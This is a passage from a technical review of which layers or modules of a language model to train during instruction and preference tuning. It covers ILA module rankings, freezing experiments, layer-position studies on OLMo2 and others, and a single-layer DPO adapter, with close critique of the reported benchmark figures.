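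A smaller pilot experiment in the 2024 version also suggests that many choices would work. Shi and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, training only one kind of module at a time. Training just the feed-forward modules, 96 of the 225, gave 3.92 on MT-Bench, and training just the attention modules gave 3.82, compared with 3.98 for LoRA in all modules. The 0.16 drop for attention is hard to separate from noise, although Shi and colleagues took it as a sign that the components differ considerably. The feed-forward modules came close to the full score without any ranking. In the LISA tests, training only the embedding table and output head had already recovered much of the MT-Bench gain, so a small set of weights may be enough to score well on this benchmark.

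### Freezing the lowest quarter

The other main test freezes the lowest-ranked quarter of the modules, about 56, and tunes the rest. The table gives MT-Bench scores judged by GPT-4o. "Full" means updating all weights.

| Model and dataset | LoRA, all modules | LoRA, top 75% | Full, all modules | Full, top 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LIMA | 3.45 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.85 |
| Mistral 7B, LIMA | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.77 |
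| Llama 3.1 8B, LIMA | 4.79 | 4.93 | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 3.80 | 3.99 | 3.72 | 3.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 4.89 | 5.02 | 4.78 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 5.43 | 5.55 | 5.32 | 5.42 |

Freezing raised the score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.14 on average. MMLU rose in 11 of them, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Llama 2 13B gained 0.12 on LIMA and 0.13 on No Robots. Most of these gains would mean little alone, but their consistency is harder to explain by chance. Shi and colleagues trained the frozen versions with the settings they had chosen for the baselines, so the gains don't come from a longer search for good settings.

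The size of the gain is much less certain, because it depends on the judge. For Mistral 7B tuned on LIMA with LoRA, the gain was 0.46 with GPT-4 and 0.11 with GPT-4o. For Llama 2 7B, it was smaller with GPT-4 (0.12) than with GPT-4o (0.27). These figures are based on averages of three evaluations per model, with no range given and no repeated training runs to show how much the models vary.

AdaLoRA moves LoRA's rank towards the more important modules during training instead of switching modules off. It scored below LoRA with the lowest quarter frozen in all six pairings of model and dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of values for its main setting, so the comparison may understate its performance.

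### Memory and QLoRA

Training fewer modules saves memory, especially when the method would otherwise update all weights. With two examples per batch, tuning only the top 30 per cent of modules cut peak memory by 59 per cent for full tuning and 13 per cent for LoRA. It also cut the time per training step by 23 per cent for full tuning and 11 per cent for LoRA.

QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the frozen pretrained weights at low precision to save memory. Combining it with the ranking reduced peak memory from 25.6 to 17.5 GiB, low enough for a 24 GB graphics card. But the ranking itself comes from LoRA training in every module, so someone whose hardware can't fit that training would need a ranking that another group has computed for the same model.

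The evidence that QLoRA keeps its quality with fewer modules is weaker. In the 2024 version, Shi and colleagues conclude that tuning 30 to 75 per cent of the modules maintains or improves the scores. The supporting table is labelled as covering Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but nearly every row matches, to two decimal places, a row elsewhere in the paper for Llama 2 13B with ordinary LoRA. The MMLU scores of about 54 also fit the 13B model better than Llama 2 7B, which scores 43 to 46 in the other tests. If the figures do belong to the 13B model, they have no bearing on QLoRA, but they add a second case in which 30 per cent of the modules was enough, with an MT-Bench score of 4.54 on LIMA against 4.43 for all modules.

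### How stable the ranking is

Shi and colleagues report that ILA finds nearly the same modules whichever instruction dataset they use. The top 75 per cent of modules in two rankings from different datasets have a Jaccard similarity (the number of modules in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of about 90 per cent.

Sets this large overlap heavily by chance. If each ranking picked 75 per cent of the modules at random, about 0.75² = 56 per cent of the modules would be in both sets and 1 − 0.25² = 94 per cent in at least one, so the similarity would be about 0.6. Even if the rankings disagreed as much as possible, the similarity would be 0.5. The number of the 56 frozen modules that two rankings share is easier to interpret. The counts below are calculated from the similarities.

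| What differs between the two rankings | Jaccard similarity | Frozen modules shared, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (random choice) | 0.60 | 14 |
| The model, Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B | 0.66–0.75 | 22–32 |
| The starting value of the scores | 0.78–0.88 | 35–45 |
| The dataset | 0.89–0.93 | 46–50 |
| The random seed | 0.91–0.92 | 48–49 |

The claim about datasets is well supported. Alpaca-GPT4 has about 50 times as many examples as LIMA, and GPT-4 wrote its answers, yet the two datasets lead to freezing almost the same modules. The rankings differ no more between datasets than between different seeds on the same dataset, so any effect of the data is too small for this test to detect.

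The two models' frozen sets overlap modestly, with each containing roughly half of the other's modules. This is above chance, since random choices would rarely share more than about 20 frozen modules, possibly because certain kinds of module tend to score low in both models. The overlap is consistent with the small loss from using Llama's ranking on Mistral.

The starting value of the scores matters more than the dataset does. Shi and colleagues tried 4, 2 and 1 and describe the ranking as stable, but the runs that started at 4 and 1 shared only about 35 frozen modules. One possible reason is that the factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) in the slope is about 11 times as large at 1 as at 4, so scores that start at 4 move far more slowly and may not have separated much after 128 batches. Their stability theorem doesn't show that the ranking is stable across starting values, because it bounds the difference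 between masks computed at two neighbouring training steps, after a single step of gradient descent from the same starting point.

A layer ranking also needs some training before it is very informative. A ranking computed after 1 per cent of the run had a similarity of 0.69 with the final ranking, about the same as between rankings from two different models.

A stable ranking lets one search serve several datasets. Shi and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B on LIMA with a quarter of the modules frozen. The model scored 5.38 when they chose those modules using the ranking from LIMA itself, 5.34 with the ranking from No Robots and 5.21 with the one from Alpaca-GPT4. Freezing only the modules that ranked low on all three datasets gave 5.44. They present this as the best option, though the differences are within the usual error.

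They interpret the stability as evidence that different instruction datasets teach a model similar abilities. The stability could also come from the pretrained model, if some modules respond strongly to LoRA whatever the training data. Ranking the same model's modules on unrelated data, such as plain text in another domain, would help distinguish these explanations. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern on the much narrower task of revising text, so consistency across datasets is not unique to general instruction tuning. In that task, the important layers stayed the same across datasets but varied between models.

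### The reasoning test

In the revised version, Shi and colleagues extended ILA to long-form mathematical reasoning. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been alignment-tuned, and two small datasets of worked solutions, LIMO (817 problems) and s1.1 (1,000 problems). The two rankings had a Jaccard similarity of 0.86, equivalent to sharing about 44 of the 56 frozen modules, so the ranking was nearly as stable as for instruction data.

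Freezing the lowest quarter of the layers while training on LIMO raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 13.33 to 16.67 per cent. That is an increase from four correct answers to five out of 30. The 95 per cent interval for the true accuracy with four correct answers is about 5 to 30 per cent, so one more correct answer is no evidence that freezing helps or harms reasoning.

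### Counting whole layers instead of modules

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to plot an instruction-following score against the number of whole layers trained. The closest studies measure maths, code or text classification, and choose the layers in different ways.

In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) compare the vectors entering and leaving each layer before any training, and put adapters only in the layers that change the vectors most. With adapters in 16 of 32 layers, Llama 2 7B scored 47.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 42.9 with adapters in all layers, and Mistral 7B scored 72.8, compared with 69.5. Gemma 7B scored slightly lower with selected layers, at 74.6 compared with 75.1. The all-layer scores come from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in setup may explain part of the gains.

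In the paper, only the experiments on RoBERTa, a 12-layer model from 2019, varied the number of layers. On a collection of language classification tasks, the average score was 78.7 with one layer, 83.7 with three, 84.7 with six and 85.0 with nine. Adapters in all 12 layers scored 87.2, a figure taken from an earlier paper. Three layers were enough for most of the improvement, but tuning has to change a model far less for it to pick a label than for it to write answers as an assistant.

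Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, use a similar rule based on the angle between a layer's input and output vectors, and report untuned scores. On three maths tests, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 32.6 per cent before tuning, 51.8 with LoRA in all layers and 52.2 with LoRA in the selected layers, a recovered share of 1.02. For Llama 3.2 3B the share was 1.10. Both rules need only a forward pass through the untuned model, whereas ILA needs LoRA training before it can rank modules.

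The number of layers needed seems to grow with the difficulty of the new skill. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) tests adding new trainable parameters to chosen layers instead of changing their existing weights. Adding them to 9 or 10 layers performed as well as adding them to every layer and almost halved the trained parameter count, which implies that about half the model's layers were enough. Performance rose with the number of layers, most clearly on MathQA, the more complex of the tasks. LISA also needed more layers at a time for maths than for MT-Bench.

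Choosing layers at random can also fail badly. In *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of how to make models answer in the language of the prompt, tuning selected late layers restored nearly perfect language consistency. Tuning a random subset preserved some of that consistency, but task performance collapsed. A random 30 per cent of Mistral's modules might avoid this because it would be spread over most of the network, but the collapse shows why the random control matters.

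## Does it matter whether the trained layers are early, middle or late?

Position seems to matter in supervised tuning. When researchers train only one part of a network, the layers about 20 to 60 per cent of the way from input to output tend to do best, and the last layers alone tend to do worst. Most of this evidence comes from maths problems and text classification, and only one comparison graded chat answers. There, freezing the last modules of Llama 2 7B did not lower its MT-Bench score, while freezing the first ones lowered it by about 0.3 points.

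### The habit of tuning the last layers

The practice of training only a network's last layers comes from image classification. The early layers of an image model detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture, so developers adapting a model to a new task often froze those layers and trained the last ones. Researchers later did the same with BERT and similar encoders, which turn text into vectors for a classifier instead of writing new text. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) found in *What Would Elsa Do?* that tuning the last quarter of the layers of BERT and RoBERTa was enough to reach 90 per cent of the quality of tuning them all.

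*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that the best layers to tune in image models depend on how the new data differ from the old. Tuning only the first few layers worked best for corrupted images, where the input has changed but the objects to recognise have not. By the same reasoning, late layers should suit alignment tuning, which changes how a model answers more than the text it reads.

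Training only the last layers also takes the least computation, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest trained layer. *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats LoRA in the last half of the layers as common practice and compares it with LoRA in all layers. The researchers tuned six models on five text classification tasks, such as recognising the emotion in a message. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both false positives and false negatives. The other three methods in the table also save about half the computation of the backward pass.

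| Model | All layers | Last half | LIFT | LIFT★ | SALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.627 | 0.677 | 0.433 | 0.743 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.557 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.315 | 0.707 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.625 | 0.602 | 0.353 | 0.641 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.406 | 0.612 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.296 | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.712 | 0.734 |

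Tuning only the last half of the layers beat tuning all of them on five of the six models, but the two largest gaps probably reflect failed training runs. With LoRA in all layers, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B both scored 0.029 on a task with eight classes, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Of the other four models, three scored higher with only the last half tuned, by 0.050, 0.013 and 0.013, and one scored lower, by 0.023.

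One of the five tasks is also of little use for judging any method. The model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 11 of the task's 30 scores are exactly 0.399. About two-thirds of the test pairs do mean the same thing, so a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.80 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which averages to 0.40.

### Letting the data choose where to start

SALF, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed halfway point with a starting layer that depends on the training example. One forward pass gives the vector after each layer k, f(k), at the last token of the input. SALF measures how far that vector points away from the correct next token:

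d(k) = 1 − cos(f(k), v)

Here v is the direction that the output head maps to the correct token. The gain of layer k, d(k−1) − d(k), is how far the layer moves the vector towards v. SALF finds the layer with the largest gain, freezes everything before it and trains from about that layer to the end.

SALF beat training only the last half of the layers by 0.04 to 0.09 on the Qwen2 and Llama 3 models but trailed it by 0.005 on both Gemma 2 models. Gu and colleagues suggest that applying LoRA to all layers updates the early layers too often, while applying it only to the last half updates them too rarely.

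The benefit seems to come from giving early layers some training, whatever rule decides when, rather than from the measure of gain. Like SALF, LIFT★ trains from a varying layer to the end, but it chooses the starting layer without using the vectors. Averaged over the six models, SALF leads LIFT★ by only 0.002.

LIFT, the original form of that baseline, trains only the chosen layer and freezes the later ones. It scored below LIFT★ on every model, by 0.08 to 0.31. Gu and colleagues conclude that training an early layer doesn't guarantee that the later layers will use the change well. That conflicts with BAdam's results on MT-Bench, where training one layer at a time came close to full tuning. But BAdam updates all of a layer's weights for about 100 steps before moving to the next, while LIFT trains only the layer's small LoRA adapters.

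### Training one fifth of the network

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested position more directly. They took four sizes of OLMo2, an open model family, divided each model's layers into five equal segments and varied which segments got LoRA adapters. A five-digit code marks each trained segment with a 1, so 11111 means LoRA in all layers. The table gives the GSM8K scores they quote, as the share of problems solved.

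| Model | All layers (11111) | Best reported choice | First fifth only (10000) | Last fifth only (00001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 0.19 | – | – | 0.135 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (01000) | – | – |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (01110) | 0.22 | – |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (01100) | 0.25 | – |

Training only the middle layers worked better than training all layers on the three larger models, and training only the early or only the late layers worked worse. The advantage was greatest on the 7B model, which solved about a third more problems after training a single segment than after training every layer.

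That segment, 01000, lies at 20 to 40 per cent of the depth, counted from the input, or roughly layers 7 to 12 in the 32-layer 7B model. The digits must run from input to output, because Zhao and colleagues describe 10000 as the bottom and 00001 as the top, and they explain the poor result of 00001 by the fact that it adapts only the output mapping. They call 01000 "upper-middle", which could suggest a place nearer the output. One appendix calls 10000 the "top" and 00001 the "tail", but the order is the same, because another appendix describes the tail segments as the ones closest to the output.

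The pattern in these scores is uncertain, partly because Zhao and colleagues don't state how many GSM8K problems they used. Every score they quote is a multiple of 0.005, which would fit a sample of 200 problems but could also result from rounding. With 200 problems, the 9.5-point lead on the 7B model would be about twice its standard error, and the other gaps in the table would be between 0.6 and 1.5 times theirs. With all 1,319 problems, chance could not explain the lead on the 7B model, but the three-point leads on the 13B and 32B models would still be doubtful. The best choice of segments also differs between models, and picking the best of several configurations after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead.

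Comparing segments with each other isolates the effect of position better than comparing a segment with all layers. Two segments trained at the same LoRA rank have almost the same number of trainable parameters, so any difference between them should come from position. Zhao and colleagues describe the number of parameters as nearly constant when they compare a segment with all layers, but they used only ranks 8 and 64, and a rank-64 adapter in one fifth of the layers has 1.6 times as many parameters as a rank-8 adapter in every layer. They also note that the best choice on the 32B model used fewer parameters than the baseline.

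GSM8K tests maths, so these scores don't show which layers to train for instruction following. The quoted scores also don't include the untuned models, so we can't calculate what share of the gain from full tuning was recovered.

### A finer division into tenths

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 13B model with three segments and with ten, and scored the results on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech. With ten segments, each run trains about four of the model's 40 layers.

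| Depth from the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.4503 |
| 10–20% | 0.4589 |
| 20–30% | 0.4693 |
| 30–40% | 0.4761 |
| 40–50% | 0.4771 |
| 50–60% | 0.4754 |
| 60–70% | 0.4502 |
| 70–80% | 0.4215 |
| 80–90% | 0.3966 |
| 90–100% | 0.3821 |

Accuracy is nearly flat when the trained layers lie between 30 and 60 per cent of the network's depth, and it falls steadily after that. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the whole range from 20 to 80 per cent is a broad, stable region, but this test's results above 60 per cent don't support that. The segment at 60 to 70 per cent scored no better than the first tenth of the network, and the one at 70 to 80 per cent scored worse than any earlier segment. The first tenth scored 2.7 points below the peak, and the last tenth scored 9.5 points below it.

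Dividing the network into thirds gave the same order with smaller differences. The middle third scored 0.4721, the first 0.4650 and the last 0.4550.

However, it isn't clear what these accuracies mean. If the task is to classify statements as toxic or harmless, as is usual with ToxiGen, random guessing would be right about half the time, and every score in the table is below that. Zhao and colleagues give no ToxiGen score for the untuned model or for LoRA in all layers, so the table could show either which layers learn the task best or which do the least damage when trained on their own. The shape of the curve is evidence that position matters, but not that the middle layers learned to recognise toxic text.

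### Late layers change most but do poorly alone

Full tuning changes the late layers more than the others. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the attention matrices of each layer moved during tuning:

ΔW(ℓ) = √( Σ ‖W_tuned − W_base‖² )

The sum runs over the query, key, value and output projections of layer ℓ. In the 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. The layers' output vectors show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two sets of vectors place the same examples near each other. In the 32B model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

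The segment scores suggest that the late layers are not the ones to train, even though they change a lot during tuning. Zhao and colleagues attribute these large changes to the error signal, which is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back. On that account, a late layer changes a lot because of its position, whether or not changing it is the best way to improve the answers. This explanation may be incomplete, because most fine-tuning uses Adam or AdamW, which scale each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so a weaker signal doesn't by itself produce smaller steps.

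The measurements on the vectors are even weaker evidence about which layers to train. Each layer adds its correction to a running vector, so small changes in many earlier layers can add up to a large difference by the end.

Training only the last fifth of the layers limits what tuning can achieve. These layers receive the same vectors as before, so they can only change how the model uses information that the frozen layers have already computed. That may be enough for some changes. In *LinguaMap*, for example, tuning selected late layers was enough to make models answer in the right language. Solving a maths problem probably depends more on what the earlier layers compute, and Zhao and colleagues give a similar reason for the last fifth's poor score on GSM8K.

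They also swapped blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, which tests position without any new training. On MMLU with the 13B model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are smaller than MMLU's sampling error, so they are very weak evidence that the middle layers matter more.

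Zhao and colleagues compared these training choices on two instruction-following datasets, IFEval and MT-Bench, but measured only perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. LoRA in all layers of the 13B model raised perplexity on IFEval from 14.53 to 14.70. Training only the last fifth raised it to 14.65, the first fifth to 14.61 and the layers between 40 and 80 per cent of the depth to 14.54. The researchers take the last figure as a sign that middle layers preserve what the model learned in pretraining. It could also mean that training those layers changed the model very little, and perplexity doesn't measure whether the model follows instructions any better.

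### Freezing the first or last modules in a chat test

Of these comparisons, only the ablation by Shi and colleagues measures the quality of chat answers. They tuned Llama 2 7B on No Robots with LoRA and froze either the first modules, the last modules, a random set, or the modules that scored lowest under ILA, their ranking method. They used GPT-4o to judge the model's answers to MT-Bench and to Vicuna, a set of single-turn questions.

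| Frozen modules | MT-Bench | Vicuna | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 5.78 | 44.58 |
| First | 3.71 | 5.58 | 44.02 |
| Last | 3.99 | 5.65 | 44.61 |
| Random, seed 1 | 3.96 | 5.72 | 44.23 |
| Random, seed 2 | 3.89 | 5.62 | 43.98 |
| Lowest-ranked by ILA | 4.15 | 5.90 | 45.78 |

Shi and colleagues don't state how many modules they froze in this test. In their other tests they froze about a quarter of the 225 modules, or 56. Each layer has seven modules, so freezing the first 56 would cover layers 1 to 8, and freezing the last 56 would cover the output head and nearly all of the last eight layers.

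On MT-Bench, freezing the first modules lowered the score by 0.27 points, while the last modules seem to be dispensable. The difference was smaller on Vicuna, where freezing the first modules lowered the score by 0.20 and freezing the last lowered it by 0.13. That is a gap of 0.07, compared with 0.28 on MT-Bench.

The same paper's MT-Bench scores also vary between setups that should be identical. On the same model and dataset, LoRA and ILA scored 4.02 and 4.33 in the main results but 3.98 and 4.15 in the ablation. ILA's shift of 0.18 makes a gap of 0.28 suggestive at best.

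Shi and colleagues froze a quarter of the modules, which tests whether the rest can do without them, whereas the OLMo2 experiments trained only one segment, which tests whether that segment is enough. The first layers can contribute to a good result and still fail when trained alone, so a loss from freezing them doesn't contradict the low GSM8K score from training only the first fifth. The two kinds of test agree on the last layers, since training them alone was not enough for maths and freezing them did no measurable harm to MT-Bench scores.

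### Training one layer or five

In *Rethinking PEFT in LLMs*, which has not been peer reviewed, Pan tunes only one layer. (This Pan is a master's student in Hamburg, not the Pan behind LISA.) Pan first trains each layer in the middle third of a model on a small amount of data, then tunes only the best one on the full training set. The training uses small added modules instead of updating the layer's own weights. The table gives average test scores on GLUE, a collection of language classification tasks.

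| Model | All layers | One middle layer | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 77.1 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.7 | 80.5 | 68.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.3 | 83.2 | 71.8 |

Training a single middle layer beat training the last layer by 10 to 12 points on every model. Both options train one layer, so the difference isn't due to the number of parameters. The middle layer was chosen by searching for the best one, which gives it some advantage, but probably not one this large.

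The middle layer's lead over tuning all layers is much less solid. For Llama 2 7B, it comes from a single task, RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The middle layer scored 74.7 on it and all layers scored 58.2. Without RTE, the middle layer would average 81.4 and all layers 81.6. Tuning all layers scored higher in four of the eight Llama results (both sets of the inference task MNLI, plus QNLI and QQP), and tuning the middle layer scored higher in the other four.

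The best layer was usually number 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, 12 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 19 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, or between about 38 and 53 per cent of the depth. Pan takes this as support for the importance of middle layers, but the search covered only middle layers. The results show that a middle layer beats the last one, but not how an early layer would perform.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, chose layers from the whole network. (They are a different group from the developers of MISA.) They used CKA to compare the vectors after each layer with those after its neighbours:

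δ(ℓ) = (1/2k) Σ CKA(X(ℓ), X(ℓ+j)), for j from −k to k except 0

X(ℓ) holds the vectors after layer ℓ for a batch of texts, and k is the number of neighbours on each side. A low δ means the representation changes abruptly at that layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this happens between the 8th and 14th layers, and the representation changes little after the 15th.

A further experiment compared training only the five layers with the lowest δ, only five layers where the representation hardly changes, and the whole model. Over the first 50 steps on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, training the low-δ layers gave a lower test loss than training the other five and came close to training the whole model. The same happened on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Since both sets contain five layers, this is another sign that position matters when the number of layers is fixed.

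The finding may not carry over to alignment tuning, because Llama 2 7B Chat has already had that tuning. Liu and colleagues also restored small groups of layers in tuned models to their earlier weights and measured the test loss. In Llama 2 7B Chat, restoring layers with a low δ raised the loss the most, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.88 across five datasets. In the pretrained Llama 2 7B, where alignment tuning would start, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, so the rule that picked the right layers in the chat model would have been of little use. The experiment also measured only the loss early in training, not the quality of the answers.

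### What the best position costs

Training only the last layers gave the most consistently poor results in these experiments. The last fifth of OLMo2 1B on GSM8K, the last tenth of OLMo2 13B on ToxiGen and the last layer of three models on GLUE all did much worse than the alternatives. This pattern applies only to the very end of the network. Gu and colleagues found that training the last half worked about as well as training all layers for classification, and that half includes layers at 50 to 60 per cent of the depth, which did well in the ToxiGen test.

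The evidence on early layers is mixed. Training only the first fifth of the layers gave poor results on GSM8K, but training only the first tenth came close to training the middle layers on ToxiGen, and Llama 2 7B lost some of its chat score when its first modules stayed frozen. Position may matter less for chat than for maths. In the LISA tests, three fixed, randomly chosen pairs of layers scored within 0.07 of each other on MT-Bench, probably because the embedding table and output head accounted for most of the gain.

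The positions that work best save little computing time. By the rough count used earlier, LoRA in all layers of a 32-layer model takes 64 units of compute per step. Training only layers 7 to 12 takes 58, because the error signal still has to travel back through 26 layers. Training only the last six takes 38. Freezing the last quarter, which didn't hurt results on MT-Bench, saves no time with LoRA by this count.

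## Can preference tuning be confined to a few layers?

Preference tuning can largely be confined to a few layers, judging by the small amount of evidence available. In one set of experiments, DPO on a single layer at the start of the network raised win rates about as much as DPO on all weights. However, it made one of the four models worse at follow-up questions, and another group found that middle layers suit DPO better than the first ones.

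Preference tuning needs its own test because it usually starts from a model that instruction tuning has already changed in every layer. Partial DPO only has to reproduce the gain from this last step, so the recovered share is measured from the instruction-tuned model's score. Even if tuning one layer recovers all of DPO's gain, it might not be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

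Few researchers have run this test. Only two groups seem to have compared DPO in chosen layers with DPO in all layers and then judged the answers. (Half Fine-Tuning, which freezes about half of a model's weights, also has DPO results, but it doesn't confine training to a few layers.)

### The first layers against the last

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, 2025) instruction-tuned all the weights of four pretrained models on UltraChat, a set of multi-turn conversations. They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a set of preference judgements on single-turn answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged the tuned models' answers instead of the usual GPT-4 models, so the scores are not comparable with published ones.

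DPO was run on either the first or the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with the rest frozen. The recovered shares below are calculated from the reported win rates, and "all layers" means that all weights were updated.

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Recovered share | Arena-Hard | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.06 | – | 3.60 | – |
| Last layer | 4.03 | 0.06 | 8.20 | 0.20 |
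| Last three layers | 4.05 | 0.06 | 10.40 | 0.30 |
| First layer | 14.94 | 0.69 | 24.80 | 0.94 |
| First three layers | 16.38 | 0.78 | 25.30 | 0.96 |
| All layers | 20.16 | 1 | 26.20 | 1 |

The first layer did far better than the last, although both have the same number of weights, and the gap is much too large to be sampling error. Training the last layer lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.67, and training the last three lowered it to 6.32. The starting model had scored 6.99 on the first turn and 6.43 on the second. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the same pattern on Llama 3.2 3B, where the first layer recovered 0.77 of the AlpacaEval gain and the last layer 0.08.

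The learning rate may explain part of the gap. All four partial runs used a rate of 5×10⁻⁶, ten times the rate for full DPO on this model. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, raising the rate for full DPO by the same factor cut its AlpacaEval score from 25.20 to 12.05. A lower rate might have damaged the last layers less, and might also have changed the result for the first layers. The comparison also omits the middle layers.

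### A new layer in front of the first

Zhu and colleagues used this result to design an adapter that trains one new layer with DPO and leaves the original model unchanged. They place a copy of the first layer before the original, so a 32-layer model has 33 layers. In the copy, they set the last matrix of the attention part and of the feed-forward network to zero. The copy then passes its input through unchanged, so before training the enlarged model gives exactly the same answers as the original. The copy can still learn from the first step because its other matrices keep their pretrained values, which lets the zeroed matrices receive a gradient.

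The new layer works better when it starts with pretrained weights. On Qwen2.5 7B, the AlpacaEval score after DPO was 25.74 with the copied layer and 20.00 with a randomly initialized one.

Because the original layers stay intact, users can adjust the strength of the preference tuning when they run the model. Each input goes through the network twice, once with the new layer and once without it. Each pass produces a list of logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and the model combines them:

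combined logits = λ · (logits with the new layer) + (1 − λ) · (logits without it)

At λ = 0 the blend is the starting model, and at λ = 1 it is the model with the new layer in full effect. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the tuning, and values above 1 strengthen it. The double pass slows the model down and doubles the memory it needs for earlier tokens. Only λ = 1 gives a fair comparison with ordinary full DPO, because the same blending can also strengthen a fully tuned model.

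### How much of full DPO the adapter recovers

At λ = 1, the adapter matched full DPO's win rates on all four models. The table lists the starting model, full DPO on all weights, and the adapter, in that order.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Recovered share | Arena-Hard | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.55 / 8.38 / 9.13 | 1.13 | 2.80 / 15.60 / 14.80 | 0.94 |
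| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.83 / 11.44 / 11.53 | 1.01 | 2.00 / 11.60 / 11.00 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.42 / 25.20 / 25.74 | 1.03 | 8.30 / 45.50 / 45.10 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.06 / 20.16 / 20.45 | 1.02 | 3.60 / 26.20 / 24.40 | 0.92 |

The adapter was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval and slightly behind on Arena-Hard every time, by margins that could be chance. The shares are more reliable than most in this field because full DPO raised win rates several-fold.

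Zhu and colleagues say they report the best configuration for each method, but their full-DPO baseline for Qwen2.5 7B was not the best in their search. A full-DPO run with a smaller β scored 26.94 on AlpacaEval and 46.70 on Arena-Hard. Against that run, the adapter's shares are 0.94 and 0.96.

Some of the new layer's success may come from its settings. With the same β and learning rate as in the first-against-last test, adding the new layer gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 17.66 on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.94 for tuning the existing first layer. The Arena-Hard scores were almost equal, at 25.40 and 24.80. Most of the effect seems to come from training a layer at the start of the model, whether that layer is new or not. Adding two or three new layers gave lower AlpacaEval scores than adding one.

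LoRA in all layers also came close. On Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA of rank 128 scored 24.97 on AlpacaEval with 308 million trainable parameters, while the adapter has 222 million, about 3 per cent of the model. The adapter's clearest advantage was its training time of 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for LoRA and 3 hours 35 minutes for full DPO. By the rough count used earlier, LoRA and the adapter should take about equally long, since both backpropagate the error through the whole network, so the difference probably comes from the implementation.

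### Where the adapter fails

The adapter was weaker than full DPO on the second turn of MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up question about the first answer.

| Model | Second turn, start | Full DPO | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.30 | 6.68 | 6.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.53 | 6.51 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.01 | 7.80 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.43 | 7.28 | 7.13 |

On three models the shortfall is 0.15 or less, which is within the usual error. On Qwen2.5 7B it is 1.10, and the adapter left the model worse at follow-up questions than it was before DPO. The adapter and full DPO both scored 8.21 on the first turn, so an evaluation using only single questions would not have shown the problem.

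In one failed example, the first question was a logic puzzle about executives and their parked cars, and the second asked for the car colours in order from last to first. The model ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colours in general. With "according to the above passage" added to the question, it gave the right order.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in the second-turn score to the preference data, which contain only single-turn conversations. To check this, they trained the starting model on the multi-turn UltraChat data again before training the adapter, and the second-turn score then rose from 7.20 to 7.39. But full DPO used the same single-turn data and improved the second turn, so the data alone can't explain why the score fell only with the adapter. Perhaps a single layer at the start can improve single answers only by changing how the model reads the whole conversation.

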